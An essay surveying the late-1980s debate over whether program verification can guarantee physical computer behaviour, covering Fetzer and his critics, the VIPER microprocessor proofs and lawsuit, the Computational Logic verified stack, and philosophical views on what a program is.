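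Johnson also gave an example of the certainty he meant. A radiation machine, the Therac-25, had killed several people, and he believed that it had emitted too much power after an operator's mistake. He would have put a limit on power into the one subroutine that turned the beam on. Then, he said, "you would KNOW that the program would never ask for the fatal power", though he allowed that a patient might still be harmed if the computer's comparison of two numbers failed. Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, replied that it had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Johnson's limit would not have prevented this. He was right about the condition on the hardware, but wrong about what the program needed to prevent.

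The ten were therefore right that verification specialists had published the limits of proof and that Fetzer should have cited them, but he had not invented the ambition, as they suggested. Hoare looked forward in 1969 to mathematical certainty about everything except the reliability of the electronics, and McCarthy wanted proofs to replace test cases. Neither claimed that a proof could rule out a hardware failure.

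## Is program verification applied mathematics, and does that answer Fetzer?

Several people who answered Fetzer in 1989 and 1990 accepted that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer, but thought this was not a serious objection to program verification. They thought verification was in the same position as structural engineering. An engineer who calculates how far a bridge will sag uses equations for an ideal beam. The real beam has rust and uneven welds, so the calculation can't guarantee the result, but nobody concludes that structural engineering is impossible.

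Besides the letter of the ten, the March 1989 *Communications* printed five letters on the argument itself and a five-page reply by Fetzer, according to the bibliography in *Can Programs Be Verified?*. One letter came from Lawrence Paulson, Avra Cohn and Michael Gordon of Cambridge. Fetzer admired Cohn's paper on hardware proof and was surprised to find her among them. In his answer to *Editorial Process Verification*, he wrote that the three had rejected his analysis on "peripheral grounds".

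Paulson objected in 2025 that theorems can tell us about physical things, including computers. His example was Einstein's equation E = mc², which is a mathematical theorem and relates to some dramatic physical effects. But physicists trust the equation because experiments agree with it, and Paulson himself says that theorems about models of the world are still subject to the problem of induction. Fetzer could have accepted the example as a case of relative verification.

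### How small is the gap?

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young made a more specific claim in their letter, which Barwise quotes at length. (This Smith is not the author of the moon example.) They compared a physical logic gate with the mathematical function it stands for. The function AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A physical AND gate is a small circuit with two input wires and one output wire, in which one range of voltages stands for 1 and another for 0.

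Bevier, Smith and Young admitted that the circuit does not always behave like the function. They argued that if people analyse software and hardware finely enough, down to the gates, the remaining gap is too small for Fetzer's objections to matter. They added that denying any relation between the gate and the function would mean denying that mathematics can usefully model reality, which would make physical science impossible. They regarded verification as a physical science whose goal was to predict very accurately what programs do on computers.

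Fetzer had not denied the relation. He replied that computers are complicated causal systems, whose behavior people can know only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. The two positions are compatible up to this point, because a relation can be close and useful without being certain. Whether the uncertainty is small enough to ignore depends on how often gates fail and on what the computer is doing.

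Suppose, with invented figures, that each instruction has a one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of going wrong, and that the computer carries out 10⁹ instructions a second. It then makes 10⁻⁶ errors a second on average, or one every million seconds (about 11.6 days).

| Work | Instructions | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| One computer for a second | 10⁹ | 0.000001 |
| One computer for an hour | 3.6 × 10¹² | 0.0036 |
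| One computer for a year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 32 |
| 1,000 computers for a year | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 32,000 |

Bevier, Smith and Young are right about a calculation that takes a second, since hardly anyone would worry about a risk of one in a million. But at that rate, a computer that runs for a year will almost certainly make a mistake. Hoare's program would need 10¹⁸ passes to divide 10¹⁸ by 1, and even if each pass were a single instruction, the computer would make about a thousand errors.

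Engineers can shrink the gap. If extra circuits catch and repair all but one in a million of these errors, a single computer will make an uncorrected error about once in 32,000 years. Many errors do no harm, because they alter a value that the program never uses again. In practice this supports Bevier, Smith and Young. But people can learn such rates only by measuring real devices and assuming that the devices will keep behaving as they did when measured. The claim that the gap is small is therefore an empirical premise, which is what Fetzer said the proof would need.

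The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random, but the stuck memory bit spoils every division whose quotient should be more than 0. An average error rate per instruction is of little use for faults of that kind.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) defends the view that the gap is small, even when it includes the software between the program and the gates. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes, and accuses Fetzer of inferring that nobody can verify programs from the fact that nobody can verify code. The accusation is mistaken, because Fetzer used "program" for what Hähnle calls code, and allowed conclusive proofs about abstract machines. Hähnle's argument that the gap is small is better. He argues that the tools that turn a program's text into running code introduce very few errors, and that memory and communication links can correct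 their own. A single mouse click compiles and runs a program, whereas in other branches of engineering the step from a mathematical model to a physical object is much larger.

This depends on which software lies in between. In *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct*, Stevenson (1990) asked Usenet readers for their reasons. One answered that his programs were mainly calls to the operating system and purchased software, linked by trivial computations. He thought it futile to prove his own part when nobody had rigorously defined the rest. Even if his computer's gates had worked perfectly, he would have had no model of most of the software it was running.

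### A proof as evidence

John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that advocates had oversold verification, but in their April 1989 article they also found fault with Fetzer. They said that he had confused the reasons why something is so with the reasons for believing it, by treating proofs as explanations. A high thermometer reading is a reason to believe that a patient has a fever, but it does not explain the fever. Similarly, a proof is evidence that a computer will give the right quotient, but the computer gives it because of what its circuits do.

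The charge doesn't quite fit, since Fetzer complained that proofs could not make anyone certain, and he was not looking for explanations. But it is useful to think of a proof as evidence, because evidence can be good without being conclusive. Dobson and Randell also wrote that the hypothesis "this program will execute correctly" can never be proven, only falsified. They said a proof of correctness shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible.

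The two remarks are consistent. If a computer running Hoare's program gives 0 for 17 divided by 5, the result falsifies the hypothesis, but a programmer who has a proof can suspect the compiler or the memory rather than the method.

Fetzer had little reason to dispute the claim about falsification, because he too wanted programmers to treat each run as an attempt to refute a conjecture. In a February 1990 post from an account named Philosophy Dept, he cited Dobson and Randell as support and told Charles Martin to reread them on the difference between the field's public image and its private reality.

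Programmers who used proofs described them as evidence too. In the discussion Stevenson started, Geoff Clemm wrote that the purpose of a proof is to increase confidence, and that he would be very happy with a program that failed only when the hardware added 1 and 1 and got 3. Martin said he routinely proved his programs. When he could not prove something, he assumed it and added checks that tested the assumption as the program ran. In Hoare's program, such a check could test the invariant after each pass, and it would catch the stuck bit on the first pass.

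Dudley, who had corrected the misquotation of Hoare, thought the word "proof" was part of the trouble. He wrote that an applied mathematician might predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove that the satellite will be in a particular small region at a particular time. If a proof of a program's correctness only excludes certain kinds of errors, "proof" or "correctness" has a weaker meaning than mathematicians are used to, and writers should make this clear.

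### The Fallacy of Identification

Barwise, whose article Dudley was answering, thought that Bevier, Smith and Young had conceded too much by calling verification a physical science rather than a branch of mathematics. He saw the dispute as a new case of one of the oldest puzzles in the philosophy of mathematics, which is how reasoning about abstract objects can tell us anything about concrete ones. He argued that whatever makes this possible for other subjects should make it possible for computers.

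He described two ways of doing it. Mathematicians can state assumptions about the world as axioms and derive consequences from them, as Euclid did for lines and triangles. More often they build a model of some part of the world out of numbers, sets or functions, and prove theorems about the model. The theorems are true of the world if the axioms are true, or if the model fits closely enough. Usually there is no mathematical proof that either condition holds. People trust a model because its predictions succeed, or because they built the thing it represents and understand it.

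Barwise called confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. He thought it natural for mathematicians to treat the two as the same while looking for a proof, since their intuitions about the thing guide the search. Once they finish, they have to remember the difference.

Hähnle gives an example of how easy this is to forget. A short Java procedure takes a number i and returns i + 1. In a model that uses ordinary whole numbers, one can prove that the result is always one more than the input. But Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. Hähnle says most verification tools offer the simpler model anyway, because it makes specifications and proofs much easier and people rarely intend their programs to reach the limit. The proof is sound, but anyone who takes it for a proof about Java's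 numbers commits Barwise's fallacy.

Barwise thought that the literature on verification often left it unclear whether a theorem was about a real computer or a model of one. He wrote that Fetzer was clear about this difference and his antagonists less so, but he accused Fetzer of also confusing a model with the real thing in his account of proofs. Barwise argued that the lists of formulas Fetzer counted as genuine proofs are a mathematical model of proof, and a recent one, whereas people had been proving theorems since the ancient Greeks. Some ordinary proofs also use steps that formal systems may not capture. For example, a mathematician may prove one of several cases and note that the others follow by symmetry. This is valid reasoning, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

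If formal proof is a model, then someone must also judge whether its rules capture valid reasoning, which weakens Fetzer's contrast between absolute and relative verification. Barwise was reasonably confident that most versions of the rules do, but he recalled that many published versions of the rules for variables had been wrong. The extra doubt is small, and it hardly makes a proof about an algorithm as uncertain as a prediction about a computer.

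Barwise also asked whether computers pose a special problem for applied mathematics. An equation for the moon's orbit does not move the moon, but a program in a computer's memory does make the computer do things. He answered by distinguishing the program as an abstract type, which proofs are about, from its instances, the copies in particular computers that cause things to happen. The instances are simple enough to model well. He judged the models of programs and computers used in such proofs to be better than most models in applied mathematics.

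He concluded that Fetzer was right about the limits of verification, and that all applied mathematics has the same limits. He rejected Fetzer's claim that people had little to gain from verification and much to lose. Fetzer accepted that verification was applied mathematics, which was compatible with his own argument.

### Where the comparison with bridges fails

Applied mathematicians often work with axioms that are only roughly true. Barwise said this does little harm if the world is "continuous enough", because conclusions from nearly true axioms will then be nearly true. In bridge design, for example, if the engineer's figure for the stiffness of a beam is wrong by 1 percent, the predicted sag is wrong by about 1 percent.

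A model of a computer can be almost entirely accurate and still give a very wrong prediction. The model with ordinary whole numbers agrees with Java on all but one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values of i, and for that value the answers differ by 4,294,967,296. Paulson makes a similar point about testing. A motorist who takes a car for a short drive can predict how it will manage a steep hill, but testing a computer is like driving a car that handles beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

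Barwise's comparison can survive this if people ask how likely a premise is to be false, instead of how far it is from the truth. When an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is. Take the computer in the table above, running a program for an hour, and suppose that a proof about its output has three premises that could be false, with these invented chances:

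| Premise | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The hardware makes no error during the hour | 0.0036 |
| The compiler translated the program correctly | 0.0010 |
| The proof checker accepted only valid steps | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **0.0047** |

The output then meets its specification with a probability of at least 99.5 percent, whether or not the three kinds of failure are independent. Without the proof, the table would need a fourth entry for mistakes in the program, and for a long program that entry might be the largest.

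The total, however, is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. Chip makers can measure how often memory cells fail, but nobody at Thule in 1960 could have sensibly estimated the chance that something other than a missile would produce the radar echoes of one, because nobody had considered echoes from the moon.

### From the program to the whole system

Barwise discussed this second difficulty as computer system correctness. A proof of a program shows that it computes a given algorithm, and he remarked that nobody cares about this if the algorithm is the wrong one. The designers also need a model of the system's surroundings. For a program that a person operates, that model may have to include what she believes about how the program works, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system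 is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

In his account, many so-called bugs in released programs come from situations or uses that the designers failed to anticipate, rather than from errors in the program. People can revise most models after a failure, but he warned that they might not survive a failure in air traffic control or Star Wars missile defense.

Engineers working on the most thoroughly verified systems still test for such things. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his colleagues test seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Some of their tests cover code whose correctness the proof assumes, or unverified versions of the kernel. Others measure speed or try the kernel together with other software. They also test the verified code to confirm that its interface to other programs is the one they intended, which a proof that the code meets its specification cannot establish.

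### Ladkin's refrigerator

Barwise and the others had answered Fetzer by accepting a limit and playing down its importance. Ladkin thought Fetzer's claim was false, and offered "P or not P" as a counterexample. He applied it to a refrigerator with a microprocessor. If the specification is "either the light is on or it is not", the refrigerator is provably correct whatever it does.

Ladkin repeated the argument in 2019 as a "two-line refutation". He thought Fetzer had gone wrong by leaving out specifications, but admitted that software engineers had not accepted the refutation.

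Ladkin's refrigerator example refutes the claim that nobody can ever prove, without empirical premises, that a physical system meets its specification. It also shows that a system is correct only relative to a specification. An unplugged refrigerator still meets Ladkin's specification, but it no longer meets the requirement to keep food cold.

A buyer would learn nothing from Ladkin's proof, though, and this is unavoidable. A proof that uses no premise about how the machine behaves must hold for every way the machine could behave, including every way it could be broken, so the specification must allow all of them. But a useful specification forbids something, such as warm milk, and a loose wire can always cause what it forbids.

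A conditional statement needs no such premise either, but it can be worth proving. These three statements concern a computer that runs Hoare's program on 17 and 5:

| Statement | What it rules out | Premise needed about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The computer gives 3 remainder 2, or it does not | Nothing | None |
| If the computer follows the rules of the language, it gives 3 remainder 2 | A mistake in the program | None |
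| The computer gives 3 remainder 2 | Every other answer, whatever the cause | It follows the rules |

The second statement, like Ladkin's, is true even of a broken computer. But it would be false if the programmer had set q to 1 at the start, since a computer following the rules would then give 4. We can therefore use it to tell a good program from a bad one.

Moore's sentence about gates that "behave as formally modeled", which Fetzer had mocked, is of this second kind. Martin defended it by rewriting it for a car: if the components behave as modelled, the engine will behave as predicted. He called this tautological. It is a tautology only when the prediction follows from the model, and engineers work hard to find designs for which it does.

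### What was left to argue about

In February 1990 Dudley wrote that essentially everyone agreed that nobody can prove, in the strict mathematical sense, that a physical computer will execute a program correctly. Martin, Fetzer's angriest critic, conceded that Fetzer was right to separate deductive from empirical knowledge. Fetzer granted that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics and be one method among several.

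They still disagreed about whether any of this was new. Martin said it was well known in the literature, and Fetzer replied that people had rarely stated such modest views until he provoked them. More importantly, they disagreed about how much the gap between the model and the computer matters. Barwise thought this was the real difference between Fetzer and his opponents, since both sides accepted that certainty applies to the model and that some uncertainty remains about the computer.

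How much the gap matters is an empirical question. Finding out whether people gain more than they lose from verification requires comparing how often verified and unverified programs fail. In the discussion under Stevenson's question, Martin reported very large reductions in defects per thousand lines in several small experiments where programmers proved their work by hand. He called these results only slightly better than anecdotes and said he was looking for money to do the experiments properly.

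## How far down into the hardware can a proof reach?

In the late 1980s two groups tried to extend proofs about computers down towards the circuits. In Britain, the defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed VIPER, a microprocessor for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other uses where failure could kill people. In Texas, the company Computational Logic proved a processor, an assembler and a compiler correct, with each proof resting on the one below. Both groups used refinement, a technique for linking a simple description of a machine to a more detailed one.

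### Matching two machines

Suppose an upper machine keeps a running total and has one instruction, which adds a number to the total in a single step. A lower machine does the same job with simpler equipment, storing the total as two decimal digits and adding one column at a time from the right, with a carry. The two machines add 38 to 47 as follows.

| Moment | Upper machine | Lower machine |
|---|---|---|
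| Start | 47 | 47, carry 0 |
| After the units column | (no such moment) | 45, carry 1 |
| After the tens column | 85 | 85, carry 0 |

The machines match for other numbers too. If the total is 10a + b and the number to add is 10c + d, the lower machine first adds b and d in the units column, writes down a digit u and keeps a carry k, so b + d = 10k + u. In the tens column it writes down a + c + k. Its new total is 10(a + c + k) + u, which equals (10a + b) + (10c + d), the upper machine's total.

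If the totals agree before an instruction, they therefore agree after it, so two machines that start with the same total agree at the end of every instruction. Suppose someone proves that a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 leaves 55 on the upper machine. The lower machine will also end with 55, and no further proof about columns and carries is needed.

The two machines match only at the end of an instruction, and only if the sum is at most 99. Between adding one column and the next, the lower machine's total drops from 47 to 45. Another device that read the total then would get a number that the upper machine never held. For 70 + 50 the upper machine gives 120, but the lower machine has nowhere to put the hundred and gives 20. The author of the proof must either add the limit of 99 to the theorem or change the upper machine's rule so that it drops the hundreds too.

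### What Cohn proved about VIPER

VIPER's designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, intended from the start that someone would verify it, and kept it simple for that reason. It had few instructions, and it stopped when it detected an error. They described it at four levels:

- **Top level.** A function takes the contents of the memory, the program counter, three registers and two flags, and gives their contents after one instruction.
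- **Major-state machine.** Each instruction becomes a sequence of events, such as fetching the instruction from memory.
- **Block model.** The processor becomes a set of connected units, including an arithmetic unit, which exchange information at each tick of a clock.
- **Gates.** Two manufacturers, Marconi and Plessey, designed circuits of individual logic gates from the block model.

The laboratory hired Avra Cohn, of the Cambridge group that answered Fetzer, to work on the upper levels in a proof assistant called HOL. Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, described her proof that the major-state machine matches the top level. The proof has the same form as the one about the adding machines. If the major-state machine starts at its initial event and runs until it returns there, the memory and the visible registers will hold what the top-level function gives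 for one instruction. A procedure call, for example, takes four steps. An instruction can follow any of 24 routes through the events, so the proof has 24 cases.

Cohn's proof in HOL took about six months and more than a million inference steps. Cullyer had already written a proof by hand in three weeks, but it missed several errors that Cohn found. In one of them, the major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. Cullyer knew the processor as well as anyone, so the errors he missed support the case for checking proofs by machine.

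The finished proof still covered little of what a processor does. The two descriptions use the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would hold even if that formula were wrong and made 2 + 2 equal 5. To show that VIPER calculates correctly, Cohn had to connect the top level with the block model, which describes the arithmetic in detail. Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, called this proof partially completed. She had used several million inference steps to work out what each instruction does to the registers in the block model, but had not proved that these results match the top level.

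Some of the missing steps look easy. At the top level, VIPER adds two numbers, gets a 34-bit result and keeps the last 32 bits. The block model gets a 33-bit result and also keeps the last 32. The two agree because the extra leading bits don't affect the last 32, just as the hundreds don't affect the last two digits of a decimal sum. But HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings, and money was short. For other operations, including some subtractions and comparisons, Cohn could not tell by inspection whether the results were right.

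### From the blocks to the gates

Pygott devised a method called intelligent exhaustion to compare the gates with the block model. Trying every input on a circuit would prove it correct, but two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and trying them all would take almost 600 years at a billion a second. Pygott's method skips inputs that make no difference. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. The laboratory needed more than 6,000 tests, and according to Pygott they revealed errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

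NASA commissioned Computational Logic to review this work. The resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found that nobody had proved that the 6,000 tests covered every case. The method also helps little with addition, where a carry can depend on every digit. Testing the carry out of an n-bit adder takes roughly 2ⁿ⁺² tests, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. The laboratory therefore tested the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that eight slices would work together.

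| Levels compared | Method | Result by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Machine-checked proof | Complete |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked analysis | Unfinished |
| Block model and gates | Intelligent exhaustion | No proof that the tests cover every case |
| Gates and chip | Testing and measurement | No proof is possible |

The top-level function does not include an operator resetting the processor, or the processor stopping because the memory has failed to respond. These were safety features, but a proof that relates the chip's design to the top level can't cover them. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Hunt had designed a rival processor, so they were not neutral, but Cohn had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier.

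### A pair of models

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) used VIPER to explain what a proof about hardware can establish. A proof cannot directly show that a chip does what its designers intended, because logic applies neither to an intention in the designers' minds nor to a material object that people can only observe and measure. Someone has to write a description of each, and verification then concerns "a pair of models". No proof can establish that either model fits what it describes.

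Fetzer had made the point about the chip, and Smith had made a similar one about the intention. Cohn added examples of how the models go wrong in practice. The laboratory had supplied the block model partly as text and partly as a drawing, so she had to guess some connections from the names of the lines. In her first version she swapped two names, and as a result she proved plausible results about a processor different from the one the designers intended. She found the mistake late, during an unsystematic inspection. In another case, the designers questioned results caused by a typing error and helped her find it. According to *VIPER project*, a summary of the work, most of the problems arose where people had to move from one way of describing the processor to another.

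The errors that Cohn found in the upper levels did not appear in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents. The chips were already in production when she started on the major-state machine, and on sale by the time she reached the block model. She guessed, though she said this was not an expert opinion, that a design verified only at this level was not yet significantly safer than any other. The evidence from VIPER fits her guess. Her formal proof corrected descriptions that the manufacturers had probably not used, while Pygott's less formal method found errors in the circuits they planned to make.

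She asked people who call a system "verified" to state which features the top-level description covers, how detailed the lowest description is, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. Her own block-model analysis, for example, assumed that nobody resets the processor in the middle of an instruction. An assumption like this appears in the theorem, but advertisements may omit it.

Cohn quoted two advertisements. One offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". She thought this might be just imprecise wording, since nobody can prove anything about a chip as such. The other made the more specific claim that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". She said one could call this claim false, because she knew of no formal proof at or near the level of gates. She wrote that anyone who took such claims to mean the design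 could not fail might cause a catastrophe, but she also presented her argument as a reason for more research.

Cohn warned against "a false sense of security" in her account of the first proof, which Cambridge published as a technical report in 1987, a year before Fetzer's article. But the people selling the chip made the kind of claim Fetzer objected to, and made it about equipment meant for nuclear power stations. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, Kershaw agreed with Fetzer that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

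### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, which sold tools for developing systems with VIPER, was one of the companies that had advertised the chip as proved. The claim appeared in its leaflet of December 1987 and on a form for a VIPER conference that the ministry's own laboratory held. In July 1990 the newspaper Computer Weekly ran the headline "User threatens court action over MoD chip", and Randell (1990), in *Viper and its Formal Verification*, forwarded the article to an internet forum about computer risks.

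Charter sued the Ministry of Defence. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the dispute, Charter alleged among other things that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof, and the ministry contested this. In May 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept responsibility for deaths that errors in VIPER's design might cause. According to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, the minister Kenneth Carlisle answered that theoreticians were debating how far VIPER could be said to be "proved". He said nobody had found an error in the design, and he declined to comment further because of legal proceedings. He also said the ministry was not using VIPER in any of its safety-critical systems. Three years earlier, according to Hansard (1988), the ministry had expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s.

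The case never came to trial because Charter went out of business, so no court ruled on whether the claims were true. Hansard shows that the company was in the hands of liquidators by June 1991.

MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that the demand for proofs about computers would lead to a court ruling on what a mathematical proof is. MacKenzie thought a judge in the Charter case could hardly have avoided the question, because each side could appeal to an established meaning of "proof". For Cohn, a proof was a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic, and VIPER had no such proof down to its gates. Others used the word as mathematicians ordinarily do, for an argument that convinces competent people. Martyn Thomas, who headed a British software company, objected that if only formal proofs counted, most of mathematics would be unproved.

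De Millo and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 1979 to discredit program proofs, but VIPER's defenders could now use it to argue that the processor had the kind of proof mathematicians use. Pygott had called his 1985 report on intelligent exhaustion a "formal proof" that a specification and its gates correspond, and testing every case is a way of proving something.

The wider meaning would probably not have justified the claim about the gates as it stood in 1988. Brock and Hunt's main objection was that nobody had shown the list of cases to be complete, and mathematicians also reject a proof by cases with that gap. The ministry would have had a better argument after August 1989, when the laboratory repeated the check with a new tool. By Kershaw's account, the tool confirmed the latest version of the gate design, apart from some circuits that compare two chips. A judge would still have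 had to decide whether the designers' inspection of Cohn's unfinished analysis, which found no obvious errors, was an adequate substitute for its last step.

### The verified stack

Computational Logic avoided several of VIPER's difficulties by using one logic and one theorem prover, Boyer and Moore's, from top to bottom. Its researchers built three layers:

| Layer | Author | What the proof relates |
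|---|---|---|
| Compiler | William Young | Programs in a small part of Gypsy, and their translation into assembly language |
| Assembler | J Strother Moore | Programs in assembly language, and their translation into machine instructions |
| Processor, called FM8502 | Warren Hunt | The machine instructions, and a design made of gates and registers |

Each proof is a refinement, so the results combine. Suppose someone writes Hoare's division program in this part of Gypsy and proves that, given 17 and 5, it produces the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. Young's theorem then guarantees that the assembly program produces the same numbers, and Moore's theorem guarantees that the machine instructions do too. Hunt's theorem guarantees that the modelled gates and registers end up holding 3 and 2 in the places that represent q and r. The theorems' conditions also combine, so the numbers have to fit into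 the processor's registers and the program into its memory. The compiler, which was one of the division program's trusted assumptions, no longer has to be trusted.

For this to work, the proof of each layer must establish exactly what the proof of the layer above assumes. VIPER's top-level specification could not have supported a compiler proof. It defines addition as an operation on 32 bits, but nobody had proved that this operation adds ordinary positive and negative numbers whenever the result fits. A programmer who wanted to prove that a VIPER program adds two numbers would have had no such theorem to use. Hunt's group proved theorems of this kind for FM8502.

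They also modeled events outside the processor, using an extra input they called an oracle. It determines when someone resets the processor and how long the memory takes to respond. The theorem about instructions holds however long the memory takes, and a separate proof covers resetting. Cohn's analysis had to assume that such events did not happen.

William Bevier used the same method to verify a fourth program, a small operating-system kernel called KIT. KIT shares one processor among several tasks, and the proof shows that each task runs as if it had a computer to itself. Bevier wrote it for a separate, simple computer rather than for FM8502, so it was not built on the other verified layers. Later projects verified much larger kernels and compilers.

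The stack was a stronger mathematical result than VIPER but a weaker practical one. VIPER was on sale as a chip, but its proof was incomplete. FM8502 had a complete proof down to its gates, but in 1991 Brock and Hunt wrote that nobody had yet translated its design into the commercial languages manufacturers used, which they thought would take a single informal step. Hunt had also designed his processor in order to verify it, whereas Cohn had to verify somebody else's design after manufacturing had started. *Formal modeling and verification of microprocessors* likewise treats verification as part of designing a processor rather than something added afterwards.

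### Where the chain stops

A proof about FM8502 ends at functions that stand for gates and registers. It still needs the empirical premise that Fetzer insisted on, but that premise now concerns only the gates, not the compiler. Engineers can test a gate far more thoroughly than a compiler, because a gate with two inputs has only four cases. This is the best argument for building a stack, and it explains why Bevier and Young, in their letter against Fetzer, thought the remaining gap was small.

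But a chip is more than a collection of separate gates, because signals take time to travel, neighbouring wires affect each other, and the layout matters. Cohn thought that unsuspected errors were particularly likely to come from these effects, and that researchers still lacked useful models of them. A proof could go one level further down, to transistors, if someone wrote a good model of a transistor. But the proof would end at that model, and people would have to measure real transistors to find out whether they fitted it. *Hardware Verification by Formal Proof* (1988) accordingly defines its subject as proving that a design meets its specification "to within the tolerance of an underlying model".

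Adding levels therefore always leaves a last premise unproved. It can make that premise simpler and easier to test, but each new level also adds a description that someone may get wrong, as Cohn did when she swapped two lines.

VIPER's designers used other methods to guard against faults below the level of the gates. A later version of the chip could run in pairs that compared their results and stopped if they differed. Kershaw saw this precaution and the proof as complementary, because comparing two chips can't reveal a design mistake that they share. The verification also didn't cover faults in the manufacturers' design software or in the manufacturing itself, so his laboratory paid for a second, independent gate-level design of VIPER in a different technology.

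## Is a program a text, an abstract object or a physical process?

The proofs at Computational Logic extended down to a description of gates but did not cover the physical gates. Whether such proofs verify a program depends on whether programs are mathematical or physical. Fetzer considered them physical because he used "program" for something a machine can run, while many of his critics considered them mathematical. Philosophers have given several answers to what kind of thing a program is, and these lead to different verdicts on Fetzer's thesis that no proof can guarantee what a program does.

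### A sorting routine and one bad run

The following routine puts three numbers, held in a, b and c, into ascending order:

```
if a > b then swap a and b
if b > c then swap b and c
if a > b then swap a and b
```

The specification requires the same three numbers at the end, with a ≤ b ≤ c. The proof is short. Swaps only reorder the numbers, so they remain the same three. After the first line, a ≤ b. The second line puts the larger of b and c into c, which then holds the largest of the three. The third line puts a and b in order.

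Suppose a computer runs the routine on 3, 1 and 2, and a stray particle strikes the memory just after the first line runs, changing one bit of b. The value of b changes from 3 (011 in binary) to 7 (111).

| Moment | a, b, c by the rules of the language | a, b, c in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| After the first line | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| After the particle strikes | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 7, 2 |
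| After the second line | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 7 |
| After the third line | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 7 |

The run ends with numbers in ascending order, but there was no 7 in the input.

"The program" here could mean at least three things: the printed listing, the mathematical function that pairs every input with its sorted version, or the run itself. The function pairs (3, 1, 2) with (1, 2, 3), for example.

### The listing and the function

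Little can be proved about the marks in the listing alone, so a proof about the listing is also about the rules of its language. In a language where > meant "is less than", the same listing would put numbers in descending order. The philosopher Raymond Turner regards those rules as a mathematical theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. In one common form, a rule ⟨P, s⟩ ⇓ s′ means that program P, started in state s of an abstract machine, ends in state s′. From such rules one can derive that the routine, started with 3, 1 and 2, ends with 1, 2 and 3. The bad run does not contradict this theorem, because the theorem is about the states of an abstract machine.

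The function is a simpler object, a set of pairs of inputs and outputs, and Hähnle uses such sets to define what a program means. A function can be the wrong one for a customer's needs, but it can't malfunction at a particular time, because nothing happens in it. It also leaves out most of what a programmer writes. A routine that tried every arrangement of its numbers until it found one in ascending order would compute the same function, but with fifty numbers it would take longer than a human lifetime. An algorithm includes more detail than the function and less than the listing, and logicians disagree about how much. Yuri Gurevich defines step-by-step algorithms through abstract machines. Yiannis Moschovakis objects that many different abstract machines carry out the same sorting method, and identifies the method with a system of equations instead.

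On all these readings the program contains no mistake, the particle is irrelevant to it, and a proof about it can be conclusive.

### Two levels, or patterns all the way down

In 1978 the philosopher James Moor called the distinction between software and hardware a myth. He accepted that it was useful but denied that it separated two kinds of thing. One can examine any program as a set of instructions or as the physical state of whatever stores them, and he thought no program exists without some physical form, even if only ink on paper. Where people draw the line depends on their work. A programmer may count the machine's own instructions as hardware, while an engineer who builds a fixed program into a circuit may call many of the physical parts software.

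On Moor's view, a program can be sound both as instructions and physically while a run of it goes wrong. In the bad run, the routine is correct as a set of instructions. The copy in the computer's memory is also intact, because the particle changed only a number the routine was working on.

Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, went further and defined software as pattern, meaning any definite structure. He tried to narrow the definition by requiring that a machine be able to read and execute the pattern, but found that these requirements excluded nothing. Any finite pattern can take a physical form, and for any string of bits, a clever person could invent a language and a machine that made the string do something interesting. Even random bits crash a computer that tries to run them, and Suber saw no good reason to deny that a crash is an execution. He concluded that everything is software,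 including hardware, the papers on his desk and the trees in the Yukon.

He conceded that some patterns are much further than others from running on any existing machine. This does not satisfy Irmak, who points out in *Software is an Abstract Artifact* that clouds have patterns without being patterns. Irmak adds that a theory that puts Microsoft Word and the skin of a coral snake in the same category fails to explain what is distinctive about Word.

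Suber himself saw that the bad run raises a further difficulty, because 1, 2, 7 is no worse as a pattern than 1, 2, 3. He concluded that without the programmer's purpose there is no non-arbitrary way to tell a good execution from a crash, although he left open the possibility that purposes themselves arise from patterns. If software is only pattern, nothing in the bad run is incorrect, and a proof can be about the pattern only after someone has chosen a language in which to read it. A failed run is still a run of the program, and Suber warned against defining bad software as no software at all, a mistake he thought philosophers had made about bad art and bad laws.

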